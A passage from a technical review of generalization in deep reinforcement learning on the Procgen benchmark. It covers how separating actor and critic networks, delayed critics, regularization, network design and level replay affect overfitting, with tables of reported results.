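This problem should matter most for DQN, because it chooses actions by comparing its value estimates. In the two-level example, wasting a step changes the value by less than 0.01, while the values of the two levels differ by 2.35. The network has to represent both differences, although only the smaller one affects which action is best. PPO's critic relies less on bootstrapping, because with the usual Procgen settings its targets include an average of about 20 steps of actual rewards before using a value estimate.

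One way to discard distortions from training is to train a new network to copy the finished policy. Lyle and colleagues found that the copy did better than the original on new Procgen levels. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes that the copy never receives the critic's gradients, so the original actor and critic need not be fully separate. The copy can still inherit the original policy's mistakes.

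### Delayed critics

Moon and colleagues measured how memorization in the critic changes with the number of training levels. Their measure, stiffness, is the cosine similarity between the updates computed from two states. It is 1 if the updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they conflict. They trained PPG agents on 1 to 200 levels for 8 million steps, and in most games the critic's average stiffness fell as the number of levels grew. They conclude that more levels lead to more memorization, since the critic gets less data on each one.

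This seems to contradict Raileanu and Fergus, who found that critics memorize less with more levels. However, one study used up to 200 levels and the other used 200 or more, and they measured different things. Stiffness may also fall because states from different levels have less in common, whether or not the critic memorizes them.

Experiments that restrain the critic directly give better evidence. Moon and colleagues lowered its discount from 0.999 to 0.995 and, separately, penalized large value estimates. Each change raised PPG's average score by about ten percentage points on both training and new levels. The lower discount cannot have worked by hiding the length of a level, at least in games like the two-level example, because it would change the values there to 6.06 and 1.35, twice as far apart as before. It may help by making the critic's targets depend less on distant and uncertain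 rewards.

Both restraints eventually kept the critic from learning the true values. Moon and colleagues therefore proposed Delayed-Critic Policy Gradient (DCPG), which restrains the critic mainly at the start. Like PPG, it alternates between phases, but it uses one shared network. While the policy trains, a penalty discourages changes to the value estimates. The value function then trains on the data from many rounds at once, while another penalty discourages changes to the policy. Because the estimates lag behind an improving policy, they are too low at first and catch up later.

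The table gives average scores over all 16 Procgen games and ten runs, as percentages of PPO's.

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| DAAC, one setting for all games | 104 | 137 |
| PPG | 137 | 160 |
| DCPG with an extra, undelayed critic | 148 | 174 |
| DCPG | 149 | 185 |
| DCPG that also learns the game's dynamics | 153 | 202 |

DCPG's policy and value function share every layer except the heads, yet DCPG did much better than the methods with separate networks, so sharing is not harmful in itself. The version with an extra critic trained a separate value network without delay to evaluate actions, and used the delayed value network only to shape the policy's features. This version recovered more than half of DCPG's lead over PPG on new levels, so much of the benefit comes from better features.

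In the last version, the network also learns to recognize whether a given action leads from one observation to the next. This task depends on how the game works, which is largely the same in every level.

### What the actor and critic encode

A more direct test is to measure how much the features reveal about the level. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, did this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They prove that the generalization gap cannot exceed a limit that depends on I, the mutual information between the actor's features and the identity of the training level:

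Gap ≤ √(2D² × I / number of training levels)

D is twice the largest possible return. If the features contain no information about the level, the gap must be zero. Otherwise the limit is loose. With returns of up to 10 and 200 training levels, features that fully identify the level give I = ln 200, or about 5.3, and limit the gap to 4.6. With half that information, the limit would still be 3.3, more than twice PPO's gap on Ninja in the table above.

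Garcin and colleagues trained three algorithms on Procgen, each with shared and with separate networks. The observations contain information about the level, and the table shows how much of it the actor's features retained.

| Algorithm | Shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65% | 52% |
| PPG | 70% | 76% |
| DCPG | 78% | 76% |

With PPO, separating the actor and critic networks reduced the level information in the actor's features, as Raileanu and Fergus would expect, while the critic's features retained 88% of that information. The actor specialized in information about actions, and the critic in information about values and how one observation follows another. Scores improved on both training and new levels. The second network's extra weights do not explain the improvement, because separate networks also beat a shared network four times as large.

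With PPG, separation raised the actor's level information, and with DCPG it made no clear difference. Garcin and colleagues argue that the kind of value information the actor absorbs is what matters. Some of it applies only to one level, such as the distance to an unseen goal, and some applies to all levels, such as the danger of standing next to an enemy. PPG trains its value head on data from 32 rounds at once, and this variety should favour information the levels share. In their experiments, training on larger and more varied batches increased both the value information in the actor's features and the agent's score. Extra training updates accounted for most of the increase in level information.

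Garcin and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the role of advantages in DAAC. They trained separate PPO networks with and without an advantage head, using the same weight for the advantage error and the same numbers of passes as DAAC. The head made no noticeable difference to the scores, which also contradicts the claim that separate networks cannot learn well without such a signal. Cobbe and colleagues had seen separate networks fail, but in longer training runs and perhaps with less training of the critic on each batch.

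Even with separate networks, the critic affects the actor, because its estimates determine which actions training reinforces. With PPO, separation increased the value information in the actor's features by 37%, even though those features were no longer trained on value errors. The increase came from the agent visiting situations that contained more information about value, while the share of that information captured by the actor stayed at about 90%. Garcin and colleagues found that the critic's influence on the agent's experience generally lowered performance.

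### Which explanation fits best

PPG's actor retains more level information than PPO's and still scores higher on new levels, which suggests that separation does not help mainly by removing this information. Some of the information is also harmless, since a policy that uses the layout of a maze must have features that differ between mazes. When Raileanu and Fergus gave observations new backgrounds, the features of DAAC and IDAAC changed less than those of PPO, but the action probabilities showed no clear difference between methods. They point out that duplicate actions make the comparison of probabilities unreliable. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions, as Keshari did for Miner, would make it more informative.

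Interference between the two objectives explains more of the results. If they interfere, separating them should improve learning in general, and PPG did improve by similar proportions on training and new levels. Interference also explains why a single network does well when it is trained on the two objectives in turn. *DNA* (2022) describes another two-network method and gives a related reason for the separation, which is that policy learning is much noisier than value learning and so needs different settings. But interference alone does not explain why DAAC's advantage over PPO was about twice as large on new levels as on training levels in the original study.

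The amount and variety of data may account for much of the rest. PPG and DCPG both train the value function on many rounds of experience at once, and Garcin and colleagues found that variety mattered even when the number of updates stayed the same. The main weakness in the evidence about level information is that their networks trained for different numbers of passes over each batch: three for the shared PPO network, but one for the separate actor and nine for the separate critic. An actor that sees each batch only once has less chance to memorize it, so the fall from 65% to 52% may come partly from the number of passes. Training separate networks with three passes each would show how much of the fall comes from separation itself.

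## What regularization, augmentation and larger networks change

Besides changing how the critic learns, an experimenter who cannot add levels can try to reduce overfitting by constraining the network's weights, altering the images it trains on, making the agent's actions more random, redesigning the network, or changing how often each level comes up. Most of these methods have raised scores on new levels in at least one experiment. Some have also shrunk the gap between training scores and scores on new levels by making the agent worse on its training levels.

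### How the methods work

A weight penalty, or L2 regularization, adds the squares of all the network's weights to the loss that training minimizes:

total loss = loss on the agent's experience + (λ/2) × Σ w²

Weight regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the loss, so a large weight is worthwhile only if it reduces the rest of the loss by more than the penalty it adds. Dropout sets each unit's output to zero with a fixed probability during training, so the network cannot depend on a few units. Batch normalization rescales each feature using its mean and spread over the current batch of screens. The same screen therefore produces slightly different features in different batches, and this noise makes it harder to fit the training data exactly.

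None of these methods identifies which features are irrelevant. In the two-number example from the discussion of timers and backgrounds, a weight penalty would even favour the two equal weights that fail when the second number changes sign. The squares of those weights, 0.5 and 0.5, sum to 0.5, while the squares of 1 and 0, the weights that ignore the second number, sum to 1.

Image augmentation can break such a correlation by altering the agent's observations in ways that should not affect the right action. If the experimenter flipped the sign of the second number at random during training, the best weights would be 1 and 0. But the experimenter has to know what is safe to alter. Mirroring a CoinRun screen, for example, would put the coin on the left while training still rewarded the agent for running right.

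### CoinRun with 500 levels

Cobbe and colleagues tested weight penalties and dropout on IMPALA agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels. Without either method, the agents solved 99.2% of their training levels and 80.3% of new ones. The best weight penalty was 0.0001 and the best dropout probability was 0.1. Both methods narrowed the gap between training and new levels. Dropout narrowed it less, even though the dropout agents trained for 512 million steps instead of 256 million because they learned more slowly.

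Batch normalization after every convolutional layer also raised the test score, as did an augmentation method, based on Cutout, that covers rectangular areas of varying sizes with random colours. Agents trained with augmentation, batch normalization and a weight penalty together did only slightly better than agents trained with one of them. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the methods address similar causes of overfitting, which would explain why combining them helps so little.

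Making the agent's behaviour more random helped more than any of these. In one experiment, Cobbe and colleagues sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one. In another, they raised PPO's entropy bonus, which encourages varied actions, above its usual weight of 0.01. The two changes had similar benefits. They had little success combining either change with the other methods, and could not explain why.

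The ranking of methods is less certain than the finding that each one helps. Agents trained with random actions or larger entropy bonuses ran for 512 million steps, twice as long as those trained with weight penalties. Every run also used the same 500 levels, so the three to five runs per setting do not show how much the results depend on those levels.

### Why randomness did less in mazes

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues got a less encouraging result in their mazes, where agents could memorize the training levels despite sticky actions and random starts. The two studies measured different things, and a method can raise the score on new levels, as in CoinRun, while leaving the agent able to memorize its training levels.

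The games also differ in what an agent can learn from a random action. In CoinRun, a random jump may leave the character at an unusual distance from a saw. The way to avoid a saw is the same in every level, so the agent gets extra practice at a skill it can use elsewhere. In a maze, a random step moves the agent to a neighbouring cell, but the exit stays in the same place. An agent that recognizes the maze can learn the way out from each cell, just as the memorizing agent in the corridors could learn a direction for every cell of a red corridor.

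This explanation fits both results, but neither study tested it. Training agents with random actions on RandomMazes, Cobbe and colleagues' maze game, could test it. They expected the benefit of random actions to vary between games and to be smaller in games that are already unpredictable.

### Regularized DQN in unfamiliar flavours

Farebrother and colleagues combined dropout with a weight penalty of 0.0001 in DQN. The dropout probability was 0.05 in the three image layers and 0.1 in the next layer. They trained the networks for the usual 50 million frames in the default flavour, ran the zero-shot tests, and then fine-tuned the networks (continued training them) for another 50 million frames in each new flavour. The last column of the table gives the score of ordinary DQN agents trained for all 100 million frames in the new flavour.

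| Game and change | Plain, zero-shot | Regularized, zero-shot | Plain, fine-tuned | Regularized, fine-tuned | New flavour only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, faster traffic with buses | 0.2 | 5.8 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| Freeway, the same, collisions send the chicken back | 0.1 | 4.4 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 2.5 |
| Freeway, varying car speeds | 15.8 | 20.6 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 32.8 |
| HERO, starts at level 5 | 82 | 117 | 497 | 4,105 | 5,027 |
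| HERO, starts at level 10 | 34 | 30 | 93 | 211 | 324 |
| Breakout, invisible bricks | 43.4 | 31.0 | 69.1 | 96.1 | 55.2 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 259 | 456 | 926 | 1,034 | 980 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields and wider ship | 140 | 146 | 799 | 920 | 907 |
| Space Invaders, hidden aliens | 179 | 290 | 574 | 583 | 568 |

Regularization raised the zero-shot score in seven of the nine flavours, but most of the gains were small or uncertain. In the first two Freeway flavours, the regularized agents scored hardly more than an agent that always moves up. The clearest gain was in the Freeway flavour with varying speeds, where the score rose from 15.8 to 20.6, far above the score from always moving up. In Space Invaders, the regularized agents' scores varied so much between the five runs that the gains could be due to chance.

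The Freeway results may also be too favourable, because Farebrother and colleagues chose the dropout and penalty settings on that game, partly by looking at scores in two of the flavours in the table. They used the same settings in the other three games without further tuning, so those results are a fairer test.

Regularization helped more after fine-tuning. Agents fine-tuned from a regularized network beat those fine-tuned from an unregularized one in all nine flavours. In six, they also beat agents that had trained in the new flavour for all 100 million frames.

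Farebrother and colleagues conclude that regularization produces more general features. Another of their experiments supports this in Space Invaders but not in Freeway. They kept only the three image layers of the regularized network and reset the rest to random weights. In Space Invaders with moving shields, the agents reached 998 points after fine-tuning, close to the 1,034 reached with the whole network. In the first Freeway flavour, the agents scored 0.7, compared with 25.4 with the whole network. In Freeway, the whole network probably carried over the habit of walking up, which lets the agent find its first rewards in heavy traffic.

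### Telling less overfitting from faster learning

In Breakout, regularization almost eliminated the difference in the agent's performance between the default game and the new flavour, but it made the agent worse at both. The table compares this result with the one for Freeway.

| Agent | Default game | New flavour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway with varying speeds, plain | 31.4 | 15.8 | 15.6 |
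| Freeway with varying speeds, regularized | 25.9 | 20.6 | 5.3 |
| Breakout with invisible bricks, plain | 72.5 | 43.4 | 29.1 |
| Breakout with invisible bricks, regularized | 34.1 | 31.0 | 3.1 |

In Freeway, the difference between scores in the default game and the new flavour shrank by 10.3 points, of which 4.8 came from better play in the new flavour and 5.5 from worse play in the default game. In Breakout, the whole reduction came from worse play in the default game. This was mainly because the regularized Breakout agents learned slowly, since another 50 million frames of training raised their default score from 34.1 to 66.4.

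A higher test score can be misleading in a different way. If a method makes an agent learn faster, its scores will rise on training and new levels alike, even if it memorizes as much as before. Three comparisons help to separate the two effects:

- Train agents with and without the method on a new level in every episode. They have no fixed set to memorize, so any improvement there comes from better learning.
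- Compare saved copies of the two agents that have the same training return. If the agent trained with the method scores higher on new levels, it has overfitted less.
- Train both until their training returns stop rising, in case one is only slower.

When trained on 500 CoinRun levels, agents with the Nature and IMPALA networks solved almost the same share of those levels, but the IMPALA agents solved about ten percentage points more of the new ones, so most of that lead must come from less overfitting. With 100 training levels, the two networks did about equally well on new levels, so the deeper IMPALA network helped only when agents had more levels to train on.

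The same distinction matters for methods that aim to raise the test score directly. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin and Elbers (2025) trained a second network to predict from an agent's weights how well the agent would generalize, then added that prediction to PPO's training objective. They report better generalization, but they define it as average reward on new levels, so an agent that plays better on all levels would also score higher.

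### Network size and pooling

In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues found that wider networks did better on new levels, even though their greater capacity to memorize might be expected to make them overfit more. They trained agents on 500 levels of each game, using the IMPALA network at one, two and four times its normal width. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of weights. The small Nature network almost completely failed to learn.

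The wider networks also learned faster when agents trained on the full range of levels. By the first comparison above, at least part of their advantage comes from better learning. The average test scores do not show how much comes from reduced overfitting.

Later work suggests that the arrangement of the weights matters as well as their number. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) examined the connection between the IMPALA network's convolutional and fully connected layers. At double width, the last convolutional layer produces 64 feature maps of 8 by 8 values. IMPALA flattens these into 4,096 numbers and connects each one to 256 units, which takes about 1.05 million of the network's 1.44 million weights. Their version, Impoola, first averages each map into a single number, which reduces the connection to about 17,000 weights and the whole network to 409,000.

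Averaging also makes the network less sensitive to where things are on the screen. Trumpp and colleagues tested this in BigFish by moving all the fish together by up to eight pixels. The shift changed the IMPALA agent's action probabilities substantially and the Impoola agent's much less. An agent can use exact screen positions to recognize a training level, so averaging may reduce overfitting by making the agent less sensitive to them.

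The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on new Procgen levels than the largest IMPALA network, with 35% fewer weights. In the easy games, the two designs scored similarly on training levels but differed more on new ones, which suggests that Impoola overfits less. In the hard games, Impoola scored higher on both. It also did better when agents trained on the full range of levels, so it learns more effectively too.

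Having fewer weights does not alone explain the result. When Trumpp and colleagues removed 90% of the IMPALA network's weights during training, its score on new levels did not improve. In the easy versions of CoinRun and Ninja, the original network did better than the one with averaging, especially early in training. The view in those games stays centred on the character, so a fixed position on the screen always means the same distance from the character, which is useful information.

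### Choosing which levels to replay

An experimenter can also leave the network alone and change how often the agent plays each level. Prioritized level replay gives each level a score based on the critic's average error there, then draws the next level from a mixture of two distributions:

P(level) = (1 − ρ) × P_score(level) + ρ × P_stale(level)

P_score favours levels where the critic's predictions are poor. P_stale favours levels the agent has not played recently, which keeps the scores up to date. The constant ρ sets the balance between them.

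*DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why this reduces overfitting. As in the example of the black and blue levels, a critic often has to recognize a level to predict its value exactly. A very small prediction error is therefore a sign that the critic has begun to memorize the level, and the method plays that level less.

They tested the idea on PPO agents trained on 200 levels of each Procgen game. When the agent had played all levels equally often, a simple classifier given only the agent's features identified the current training level 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Prioritizing levels by critic error reduced this to 35%. Across games and replay rules, agents whose features contained more information about the level tended to have larger generalization gaps, with a correlation of 0.6.

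Garcin and colleagues also tried a rule that directly favours levels that are hard for the classifier to identify. It cut the classifier's accuracy to 19% and produced the smallest gap of all the rules. But the agents learned less, so they had the worst scores on new levels, and choosing a rule by its gap alone would have meant choosing this one.

Prioritizing by critic error usually struck a better balance, though it did not improve the test score in three of the 16 games. In Miner, one of the three, the gap between training and test scores shrank as the researchers added levels, but only because the training score fell. The agents still did well on the mix of levels they had practised, but that mix had drifted from the real distribution, so they did worse when every training level counted equally.

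Garcin and colleagues' method, DRED, generates extra levels that resemble the training levels. A neural network learns to compress each level's description into a short code and rebuild the level from it. The network then generates new levels from codes that lie between those of two training levels. The researchers tested DRED in a grid world where the agent cannot see the goal from a distance, but green moss is more common near the goal and orange lava is more common far from it.

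Starting from 512 levels, DRED's agents earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method on held-out levels, and two to three times as much on harder ones. Methods that generated levels without imitating the originals had small gaps between training and held-out scores, but both scores were low because the generated levels did not preserve the link between moss and the goal. DRED needs a simulator that can build a level from a description, which Procgen does not provide. These results also come from a single kind of grid world.

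### Procgen test scores since 2024

Jesson and Jiang (2024) report one of the highest recent results on the easy games with 200 training levels in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*. They started from VSOP, an actor-critic method that uses dropout to vary the agent's policy and so explore more. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) introduced VSOP and reports that, on new levels, the method beat PPO in eight Procgen games, matched it in five and did worse in three.

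Jesson and Jiang gave the agent its last 16 screens instead of one, used image layers that process time as well as space, and doubled the network's width. The average normalized score on new levels, where 1 is the highest achievable score, rose from 0.42 to 0.64. But the larger network did no better than plain VSOP in Jumper and CaveFlyer, and it did worse in Plunder.

The same kind of network, with eight screens and the normal width, did not help PPO overall and lowered its score in some games. Jesson and Jiang suspect that PPO collects too little new information for a more capable network to use. They did not test this directly, but Cobbe and colleagues had also found that giving PPO several recent screens made little difference in Procgen.

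In *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025) changed the geometry in which PPO's last layers represent the game. Volume in hyperbolic space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which suits the branching tree of a game's possible futures. Their agent's interquartile mean (the average after discarding the top and bottom quarters of the scores) was 0.40 on new levels, compared with 0.35 for an agent with the same regularization in ordinary space. Both scores are well below Jesson and Jiang's 0.70 on this measure.

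Comparisons between these papers are approximate. According to the audit in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, the code for Jesson and Jiang's method reports a running average instead of testing a saved network. Progress also looks slower when compared with older results, since the winner of the 2020 Procgen competition averaged 0.61 over a somewhat different set of games, with about a third of the training steps.

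The agents' average score of 0.64 is 0.36 below the best possible score. Some of this shortfall may come from games the agents had not mastered even on the training levels. Jesson and Jiang give no scores on those levels, so the generalization gap can't be calculated. With plain PPO, nearly everything an agent learns can still be specific to its training levels, as it was for Keshari's Heist agents.
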